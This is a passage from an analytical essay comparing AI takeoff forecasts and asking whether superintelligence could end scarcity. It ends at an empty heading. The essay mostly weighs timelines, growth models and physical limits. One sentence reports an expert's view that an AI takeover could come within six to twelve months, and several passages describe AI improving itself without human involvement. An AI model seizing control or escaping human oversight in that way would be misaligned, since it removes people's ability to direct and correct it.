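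The older arguments didn't include dates, so comparing them with events from 2023 to 2026 means guessing what each would have predicted for those years. Yudkowsky's view suggests one project pulling away from the rest, perhaps before AI had earned much money. Hanson's suggests many competitors selling many specialised products. Christiano's suggests steadily rising revenue and AI that helps with research long before it can do research alone, and Davidson's suggests much the same, along with huge investment. Events look most like what Christiano's and Davidson's views suggest. Several companies have models of similar ability, and according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue has kept growing tenfold a year. Hanson was right about the competition, but one general kind of model now does most of the tasks AI is used for, which is closer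 to what Yudkowsky expected.

These years are weak evidence about Yudkowsky's main claim, which is about what happens once AI can improve itself without people. They don't settle Christiano's test either, because world output still grows at around 3% a year.

### Nine months in 2027

The most influential recent forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a month-by-month story in which a fictional American company automates its own research and builds ASI by the end of 2027. The dates come from a supplement, the AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast*. Its timeline starts in March 2027 with a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher follows in July or August, and an AI vastly better at research than any person arrives in November.

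For each step, the forecasters guessed how long it would take if only people did the research, and then how much AI would speed the research up. They guessed that people would need four years to get from the coder to the researcher. They also guessed that the coder would make progress five times as fast, and the researcher 25 times. If *x* is the share of the step already completed and the speed-up grows exponentially along the way, the four years shrink to

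$$\int_0^1 \frac{4}{5\cdot 5^{x}}\,dx \;=\; \frac{4}{5}\cdot\frac{1-\frac{1}{5}}{\ln 5} \;\approx\; 0.4 \text{ years}$$

or just under five months.

The estimates for the later steps are much weaker guesses. The last step, from the vastly superhuman researcher to ASI, would take people an estimated 95 years, with an 80% confidence interval from 2.4 years to a million. That range is so wide that the length of the step is close to unknown, and the end of the scenario depends on this estimate.

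Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues say 2027 was their single most likely year when they published *AI 2027*, but their medians were somewhat later. Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Eli Lifland, another co-author, says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that they chose the year because it was close to the median of Kokotajlo, the lead author, when they started writing.

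Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that the measurable quantities in the scenario were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff would last about 18 months instead of a year, from late 2027 to mid-2029. By August 2026, their group put the pace at 70 to 90%.

Such averages hide large differences. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, points out that on the group's own estimate AI was speeding up research by only 17% of the predicted amount, while company revenue was at 80%. This was a serious miss, because the research speed-up matters most for takeoff. It was partly due to the group having since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. The 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction.

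### Coding, research taste, self-improvement

In December 2025 AI Futures replaced the scenario's calculations with a single model of the whole path, which has three stages.

In the first stage, AI becomes an Automated Coder, able to do all of a company's coding. The model estimates when this will happen by extrapolating the time horizons published by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes half the time. METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year, and that the best public models had reached 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks. If that continues, they will reach a working month in about ten months, a working year in just under two years, and a century of work in nearly four years. Kokotajlo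 has said he doesn't know whether an Automated Coder needs a time horizon of a month or of 100 years, and he is referring to tasks that the AI completes 80% of the time rather than half.

The second stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary. An Automated Coder can set up experiments quickly, but choosing and interpreting them takes research taste. The stage is short if AI already has good taste by the time it can do all the coding, and long if experiments are the bottleneck.

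In the third stage, AI improves itself without human help until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The pace depends, as with *r*, on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last. To isolate this effect, AI Futures assumes that only research taste improves, with no new chips. Each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before in the *AI 2027* calculations, but takes 120% as long in the new model's median case. If the first doubling takes three months, a 32-fold speed-up takes about eight months at the *AI 2027* rate and 22 months at the new median rate. The doublings get faster in 38% of the new simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. The full model also includes growth in computing power, so its takeoffs are faster than this comparison suggests.

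The simulations with Lifland's settings give a 26% chance that ASI arrives within a year of the Automated Coder, and a 43% chance that it arrives within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips, and because a company with unlimited AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. He expects unknown mistakes in the model to make takeoff slower in reality, but gives them less weight. The increase from 43% to 60% is large, so the 60% figure reflects Lifland's judgement as much as the model's result. His median for the whole step was about two years, and Kokotajlo's was about a year and a half.

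Takeoffs that start early also tend to be fast in this model, because AI that learns research skills quickly starts takeoff sooner and then improves faster. Kokotajlo isn't sure this is right, because if the Automated Coder took much longer to arrive, companies would have far more chips by then, which might make takeoff extremely fast.

The new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous one, which was only eight months old. Better modelling accounted for more of the change than new evidence did. In one comparison, where the difference was five years, about two of those years came from assuming less help from AI before full automation, partly because the old model had a bug and ignored diminishing returns. Modelling the computing power used for experiments added another year.

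METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also criticises the successor model, which has 33 parameters. Changing just one of them, which controls whether time horizons become easier or harder to double, can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI research around 2032.

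### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

Partly because of this sensitivity, the AI Futures Project added two other ways of dating the Automated Coder in August 2026. The one it prefers uses coding uplift, the number of times faster that software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a level of 20 for the Automated Coder:

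$$5 \times \log_2 \frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

That leads to about May 2028. This estimate depends heavily on the present uplift, which nobody knows well. The wait is 13 months if the uplift is the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, and 44 months if it is 1.04, which Kokotajlo takes from a METR experiment as something like a lower bound.

The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index, and the group guesses how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn.

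All three methods gave similar dates for the start of takeoff, which Kokotajlo found striking and took as a reason for slightly more confidence. The agreement is only modest support because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the group concedes that it may have unconsciously favored its existing views. It also provides no evidence about how long takeoff will last.

One of the August changes does affect the length, by making the fastest takeoffs less likely. The model now includes the time a laboratory needs to retrain its AI with each better algorithm, which is part of what Forethought calls the generation time. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, also allowed for delays that nobody has thought to model. In a quarter of his simulations, the step from the Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI can't take less than six months. He also capped the step at two, five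 or ten years in three-quarters of the simulations, because AI would help to produce chips.

The August update also made explicit that the forecasts assume AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. Regulation, a voluntary pause or a treaty would make the dates later.

### The report from inside Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, with access to staff and internal data, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on an internal index since October 2025, up from about 15. METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also suggested that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of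 the acceleration by October 2026, but stressed that this was a guess.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded five days later in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%. *AI 2027* had predicted it would arrive five months later. Lifland and colleagues now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

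They estimated the date of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in AI's research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI does continue their trend | late 2027 |
| The extra uplift from each point of capability keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
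| Only those runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up count | February 2027 |

The last row needs the most caution. Selecting the few runs that fit a surprising observation makes sense if the model is right and its inputs were too pessimistic, but less sense if the model has some other fault. Lifland and colleagues are still trying to work out why the model was wrong. When they also required the runs to have a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predictions became slower.

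The forecasts have changed a lot in a year. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. A reader commenting on a forum copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* interpreted its chart as giving a 50% chance of top-expert-dominating AI by July 2029. The November range gives similar odds for a date a year and a half earlier. Since the forecasts shifted this much in one report, they could easily shift back in the next.

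Others moved in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He expects a much more capable AI to follow quickly. He also reports that Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months. Christiano was the main defender of slow takeoff, but his definition always allowed its final stage to be very fast.

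Earlier in the year, Ryan Greenblatt gave a less dramatic estimate in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%.

### From AI research to everything else

A superhuman AI researcher would still be a step short of an AI that beats top experts at law, medicine and management. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report is no evidence about that step. People who expect it to take a long time usually think AI will lack data from other fields, a view consistent with everything METR found. The AI Futures Model treats the step as just another milestone of AI research, and the group behind it describes the model's conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough.

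Tadepalli also doubts the 80%. METR found that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain much of the acceleration, but he considers computing power for experiments, which is separate, a likely cause. Outsiders can't check METR's finding because, as 凤凰网 notes, the public version of the report leaves out the supporting evidence.

The best reply to Tadepalli is that an automated researcher could work on the bottleneck. Kokotajlo expects that once AI greatly accelerates research, new methods for learning from less data or learning on the job will soon follow. This seems plausible for skills that AI can practise on a computer. It is less convincing for a skill like running a hospital, where good feedback takes months and comes from real patients. The first objection is strong enough that a forecast of an automated AI researcher in 2027 shouldn't count as a forecast of ASI in 2027.

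In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and the slow process of people and institutions changing how they work. Factory owners, for example, got little from electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and jobs around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and institutions to adapt to AI especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because people will insist on testing and supervision. They also reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence on which AI overtakes humans. In their view, what matters is power over the world, which people have always increased with tools.

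Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption is persuasive, but it concerns how fast AI spreads, while AI Futures forecasts how fast AI improves. A company could have an ASI in its data centre while most hospitals still used last year's software. The two views conflict directly only if AI must be widely used in order to improve. Progress in mathematics and programming suggests that some abilities can improve without wide use, though those needed for office work and medicine may depend on it. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is therefore a stronger objection to forecasts of rapid economic change than to forecasts of rapid progress inside a laboratory.

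### Panels, markets and laboratory heads

Larger panels give much later dates. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term geopolitical questions. One milestone in the survey was AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the median expert who assumed it would happen this century said 2050, and the median superforecaster said 2047.

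The panel answered before METR's report and the models released in the autumn, and its members may also have been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18. These findings are a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but not to replace 2047 with 2027. Outperforming good professionals in *every* non-physical occupation is very different from doing well on a benchmark, and the last few occupations could take a long time.

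An earlier pilot survey by METR (2025) came closer to asking about takeoff. Participants estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in the growth of effective compute if various events happened first. Experts thought this acceleration was more likely than not if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical. The forecasters therefore disagree both about when AI will be able to do research and about how much difference that would make.

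Laboratory heads mostly give dates for AGI, and none of the forecasts below is an estimate of how long the step from AGI to ASI would take. Since 2001, Legg has put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%. In November 2026 he raised his provisional estimate for "minimal AGI", which can do typical human cognitive tasks, to 65% before 2028. Hassabis, whose definition of AGI requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, said in October that he expected it within two to three years. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI was February 2033 in early September, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures blog.

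### Different starting lines

| Forecast | Start | End | Time between them | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | self-improving AI | far beyond human level | weeks rather than years | none |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of tasks | AI can do all of them | about 3 years | AGI in 2040 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | superhuman coder | ASI | about 9 months | ASI at the end of 2027 |
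| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder | ASI | 30% within 1 year, 60% within 3 | Automated Coder in early 2032 |
| METR, February 2026 | none | 99% of AI research automated | none | around 2032 |
| *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, spring 2026 | none | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | none | 2047 to 2050, if this century |
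| Metaculus, September 2026 | none | AGI | none | February 2033 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | top-expert-dominating AI | none | researcher probably in 2027; top-expert-dominating AI 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | none | minimal AGI | none | 65% before 2028 |

Only the first four rows of the table have a duration, and they start at different points. In *AI 2027*, the same takeoff lasts about nine months if counted from the superhuman coder but only four or five if counted from the superhuman researcher. AGI could come before either milestone, and every duration in the table would be longer if counted from there.

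Subtracting one median date from another can give badly wrong estimates of the missing durations. Suppose a forecaster considers three futures equally likely. The Automated Coder arrives in 2027, 2029 or 2035, and ASI follows one, six or two years later respectively, in 2028, 2035 or 2037. The median dates, 2029 and 2035, are six years apart, but the median takeoff is two years. Subtracting medians from different groups is even less reliable, because the groups may also disagree about everything else.

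The forecasts also rest on different conditions. AI Futures assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, and the panel's medians are conditional on the milestone arriving this century. Someone could expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if companies race ahead, but a much later date after accounting for laws, accidents and pauses.

The wording of a question can change forecasts by decades. AI Futures cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. Doing every occupation should be no harder than doing every task, so the two medians can't both be right.

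## Could superintelligence end scarcity?

People who expect AI to bring abundance argue that AI will take over mental work and that robots under its control will take over physical work. Machines would then build more machines, and automated research would improve them. Energy and materials would get cheaper, and competition would push prices down towards the cost of the remaining inputs. This argument gives good reason to think the world could meet everyone's material needs, weaker reason to think most goods would become nearly free, and no reason to think scarcity itself would end.

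How soon any of this could happen depends on how fast the economy grows. Income doubles in 35 years at 2% annual growth, but at 30% it rises almost 14-fold in ten years.

| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2× |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6× |
| 15% | 5 years | 4× |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14× |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024× |

Predictions from people close to the laboratories cover most of this table. According to OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10 to 15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30% or more. Elon Musk endorsed a post by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advising people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. OODA Loop interprets this as growth of 100% a year, though two doublings in a decade would require only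 15% a year.

### From thinking to physical work

The first link is partly in place, at least for mathematics and programming. The link to physical work is more doubtful. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that the ability to do physical work would follow almost automatically, because an AI that could do every remote job, including animation and mechanical engineering, would have the spatial reasoning and real-time control needed to operate a machine. Suitable machines have existed for decades. People have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s, and industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than human ones, but engineers had to program each of the arms' movements in advance.

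The evidence that AI can do physical work is mixed so far. Language models can run robot arms and fly drones, and other AI systems have learned to fold laundry from recordings of people steering robots. But models in *Humanity's First Exam* made mistakes, such as misjudging positions, that would be serious on a building site. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares the dexterity of general-purpose robots in early 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person.

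Cost looks like a smaller obstacle. A humanoid robot has much the same kinds of parts as a car, so Binder expects mass production to bring its price down to tens of thousands of dollars. He calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour:

$$\frac{30{,}000}{30 \times 24 \times 7} \approx 6 \text{ weeks}$$

That counts 168 hours of useful work a week. If the robot replaced one person working a 40-hour week, it would take 25 weeks, plus time to cover electricity, repairs and computing. That would still be an excellent investment.

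### Machines that build machines

Doubling the number of factories today would achieve little, because there would be nobody to staff the new ones. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also produce their own workers, much more of their output could go into expansion.

To estimate how fast such an economy could grow, Binder used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder applied the mathematician John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest rate at which such a system can expand, and found that if robots and chips replaced workers, output could double roughly every year. With construction delays included, doubling would still take well under two years, and making the robots and chips ten times as expensive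 hardly changed the result. The calculation assumes AGI but neither superintelligence nor new technology.

The method has a good record over short periods. In 1945 its inventor, Wassily Leontief, predicted to within a couple of percentage points how much steel the United States would need in 1950. But the factories of 1950 worked much like those of 1945, and nobody has run a fully automated economy. Binder thinks his estimate is too low, because the production methods of 2017 were designed around human workers. The assumption that AI can do every job the machines depend on deserves more doubt.

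Investors could start the automated sector with a small share of the existing economy's output. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* shows that investing more would make the sector large sooner but would not change its eventual growth rate. Suppose existing buildings and equipment are worth three years of output, and the automated sector doubles every year. If investors gave it 1% of output annually, it would match the existing stock in just under eight years. If they gave it 5%, it would take about five and a half.

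Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first during the transition, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, then two years to double again.

Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If the economy reinvested half its output, total output would have to be roughly 20 times today's to leave enough for consumption. Output would double every 20 months at that rate of reinvestment, so reaching that level would take 4.3 doublings, or a little over seven years after the slow start. This calculation is the best available argument for abundance in the modest sense of meeting everyone's material needs, provided that the owners of the machines share the output.

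### When output can buy workers

Growth theory gives a more general reason to expect faster growth. Davidson used it in a 2021 report to explain why world growth accelerated over most of the past 10,000 years. More output supported more people, who produced more output and more ideas. This link broke in the late 19th century because people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Growth per person in the leading economies has been roughly constant for about 150 years. If companies can build AI workers, extra output will again lead to extra labour.

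Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put this into a simple model. Once AI can do all the work, output *Y* depends on productivity *A* and on a stock of machines *K* that includes the AI workers:

$$Y = A K^{\alpha}$$

Research raises *A*, but ideas get harder to find. The economy-wide equivalent of *r* is only about 0.32, so doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. If the economy doubles both its machines and its research effort, output eventually grows by a factor of

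$$2^{\alpha + 0.32}$$

With α at 1, doubling the inputs increases output 2.5-fold. Because output more than doubles, it funds a faster next doubling, and growth accelerates. This happens whenever α is above 0.68.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* dismisses such results as a trivial consequence of "knife-edge" assumptions. If the total exponent is slightly above 1, output races towards infinity, and if it is slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually win. That is correct about the distant future but matters much less for the next few decades. Suppose the exponent is 0.95 and the stock of machines initially grows by 30% a year. By the time there are 1,000 times as many machines, the growth rate has fallen only to

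$$30\% \times 1000^{-0.05} \approx 21\%$$

Erdil and Besiroglu also have an argument that doesn't need accelerating returns or any technological progress. In their second model, growth exceeds 30% a year, their threshold for "explosive" growth, if the cost of an AI worker is at most

$$\$150{,}000 \times s^{10/7}$$

where *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. They assumed that an AI worker needs as much computing power as a human brain, about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which would have cost around $15,000 in 2023. Investing a fifth of output would then be enough, and Western countries have often saved that much. But if the brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, an AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. Computing prices that halve every two and a half years would close this gap in about eight years. The calculation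 leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

Their third argument covers partial automation. Suppose AI can do 90% of tasks in almost unlimited quantity, and people and equipment move to the other 10%. Under a typical estimate of how much a shortage in one task holds back the others, output would rise 100-fold. This single jump would mean growth of 58% a year if it were spread over ten years, but less than 10% a year over fifty.

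Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but they warn that such forecasts apply growth models far outside the conditions in which they have been tested. They think regulation could delay this outcome but probably couldn't prevent it. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country, but smugglers took them abroad.

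### A model without prices

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the world economy, includes more of the engineering. Investment buys effective compute, which lets AI do a growing share of tasks. That raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more compute. An imaginary planner chooses all investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

Potlogea and Ho (2025) were surprised by how little automation it takes to produce rapid growth in the model in *AI and explosive growth redux*. Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it can do somewhere between 50 and 70%. They then added three obstacles to growth: companies don't capture all the benefits of their research, investors are unsure how far automation will go, and displaced workers can't move to other tasks. Even with all three, when AI could do 40% of tasks, growth was 12% a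 year, about the peak rate of the fastest-growing East Asian economies in the 20th century.

The model's short-term results are much less believable. Its standard settings give world economic growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the announced budget of OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. World wages total about $50 trillion a year, so a planner who knows AI will take over all that work has good reason to spend heavily. Real investors don't know this, but adding uncertainty and imperfect rewards for research to the model only reduced the planner's initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho admit they can't fully explain the gap.

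This is a serious failure because investment drives growth in the model. *GATE* also doesn't treat robots separately, which probably makes its projected automation too fast, and it leaves out technological progress outside AI, which makes its projected growth too slow. It has no prices or wages, so it can't show whether goods would become cheap or whether people without jobs could buy them.

### Why most economists expect less

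Theory alone doesn't settle whether superintelligence could end scarcity. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models whose results range from modestly faster growth to infinite output in finite time. Most economists expect results near the modest end. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a large survey in which economists and AI experts predicted major progress in AI but US growth much like today's. Asked to assume extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, they predicted growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025.

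The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives some of the economists' reasons. Power plants, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and businesses need time to adopt new tools. These are strong objections to 23% growth in 2027 but weaker ones for 2050, because two decades leave time for several rounds of construction.

Other estimates fall in between. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* estimates that an economy with AI agents that work independently would grow 3.8 percentage points a year faster, on average, than one where AI is only a tool. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, US output is 32% higher by 2030.

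Part of the disagreement may come from what people measure. Binder counts physical output and avoids converting it into GDP, which weights each good by its price. If cars became almost free, doubling the number of cars would add almost nothing to GDP. Physical output could therefore grow much faster than GDP, but this can't explain the gap between 3.5% and 100%.

### Research, energy and falling prices

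Faster research could make each machine more productive. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, or nearly a doubling every year. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it has matched the human total. That is roughly a ten-million-fold increase in ten years, enough for more than three centuries of progress if progress depended only on thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that the need for experiments and equipment raises the required effort another tenfold. Mathematics might easily advance a century in ten years, but human trials would still slow progress in medicine.

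Solar panels show how far prices can fall with mass production. Since 1976 their price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold while total installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. On average, the price fell about 27% with each doubling of capacity. If a $30,000 robot followed the same curve, it would cost about $1,200 after total production had grown 1,000-fold. The cost of the metal and energy needed to make it might stop the price from falling that far.

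Binder doubts that raw materials would hold back growth for long, because mining is only about 1% of output and even much more expensive ores would add little to total costs. Cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown to several times its size. At today's costs, an economy that used solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants instead of fossil fuels would double about every two years rather than every year.

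The argument that goods could become nearly free works best for software and manufactured goods, because machines can produce more of both, and doesn't work for land. It also depends on competition, since a company with the only capable robots could keep its prices high.

### The economy of *AI 2040*

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives the most detailed picture of such an economy. The scenario, subtitled "Plan A", is a recommendation rather than a prediction, and in it governments agree to delay ASI from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33. Countries cap growth at one doubling a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs. A reader's comment under the group's announcement quotes a footnote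 in which world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year.

The group has kept revising the scenario. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), which draws on an October rereading, reports growth of about 50% in 2032 and an employment rate that falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, reports US growth rising to a little over 80% in 2033 and staying there until 2039, which is compatible with Hamamoto's growth figure. The employment figures are harder to reconcile.

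Americans in the scenario live partly on a "citizen's dividend", which the government pays from fees on computing power and robots. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) put it at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. Hamamoto found $45,000 for each adult in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars. At 80% growth, output rises less than sixfold between 2032 and 2035, while the dividend rises 22-fold, so the dividend's share of output must almost quadruple. That roughly fits the scenario's rise in the share of labour done by AI and robots, from about 20% to 85%. It also means that people's incomes depend on a political decision as well as on growth. Dividends outside the United States average $1,200 and $9,000 in the same two years.

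Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compared growth of 50% in one year to "science fantasy". He noted that even 50% over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. Past growth rates support his view, but they are weaker evidence than usual here because no past economy could manufacture its own workers. The LessWrong reviewer, who finds the scenario more plausible than most, guesses growth of 30 to 60% a year.

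In *AI 2040*, abundance arrives before ASI. Growth passes 80% in 2033, AI matches top human experts in 2035, and development then pauses until 2040. Binder's calculation doesn't depend on superintelligence either. If both are right, people could have most of the material benefits without building anything far more capable than themselves. But this depends partly on the definition of ASI, since billions of expert-level systems working together might count as ASI.

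The people in this economy would be rich, but some things would still be scarce, such as the right to own a robot. The scenario limits the United States to 80 million robots in 2032, and a permit for one costs about $200,000, several times what Binder expects the robot itself to cost.

### What the laboratory leaders promise

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, because many expert-level AI systems would make important discoveries much more often and run better experiments. If that worked, it would help meet one basic need, medical care, but treatment wouldn't be free because hospitals would still need staff or robots to provide it.

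In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), Sam Altman wrote that intelligence and energy would become wildly abundant in the 2030s. He argued that robots would build more robots and data centres until intelligence cost little more than the electricity it used. This supports the claim that mental work would become nearly free, but cheap energy needs a separate argument because the same data centres would use enormous amounts of it. *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* (Small, 2026) describes his later plan for a national fund, paid for partly by AI companies, that would give every American a stake in the growth. The plan would also shift taxes from wages to capital gains.

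MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI could give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. In their account, this abundance would come from automating the full chain from research to factories that build more factories. Such automation could plausibly provide everyone with medicine, a large house and round-the-clock robot help, but it couldn't give everyone a private island or the status of having more than other people.

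Musk has repeatedly predicted a "universal high income". Robots could produce enough to make that affordable, but production alone doesn't give an income to someone who has no job and owns no robots. Even if everyone had a high income, they would still have to choose what to spend it on, because things would still be scarce.

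## What would stay scarce, and who would own the output?

Some things would stay scarce no matter how much work was automated. Physics sets the firmest limits. Work that machines can't yet do is a less certain limit because that may change, and scarcity caused by competition for status depends on what people want. How much of the output an ordinary person would get depends mostly on who owns the machines.

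### Heat, land and waiting

Genewein and colleagues list limits that apply to any ASI. Signals can't travel faster than light, a given space can hold only so much information, and some problems in logic have no general method of solution. Erasing one bit of information also takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature. AI chips are still far from that minimum. One that draws 700 watts and performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second uses more than 200 million times as much energy per operation, although each operation erases many bits.

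Heat could matter much sooner, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The world uses about 20 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If the economy grew 1,000-fold on nuclear power without becoming more energy-efficient, its waste heat would equal a sixth of the absorbed sunlight, and the planet would have to warm by roughly 10°C to radiate it away. Solar panels mostly avoid this problem, since they use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, but the amount of sunlight reaching the Earth limits how much energy they can supply.

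At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, 1,000-fold growth would take ten years. But the 20-fold growth he thinks would give everyone a wealthy American's living standard would add just 0.3% to the heat. Physical limits therefore leave plenty of room for abundance, but not for decades of explosive growth on one planet.

Land is scarcer in some places than in others. Trammell and Patel note in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the price of the median American house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Robots could build a house on every acre, but land near a particular beach would still be limited.

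Time is harder to get around. An ASI could skip an experiment if it could simulate the result precisely enough, but Genewein and colleagues doubt that this will always be possible for the weather, living organisms or whole societies. Finding out whether a drug adds ten years to people's lives may take many years. They also concede that they can't tell from their list whether an ASI could cure ageing or restore the climate. The list rules out an omnipotent ASI, but few predictions of abundance require one.

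### The slowest tenth

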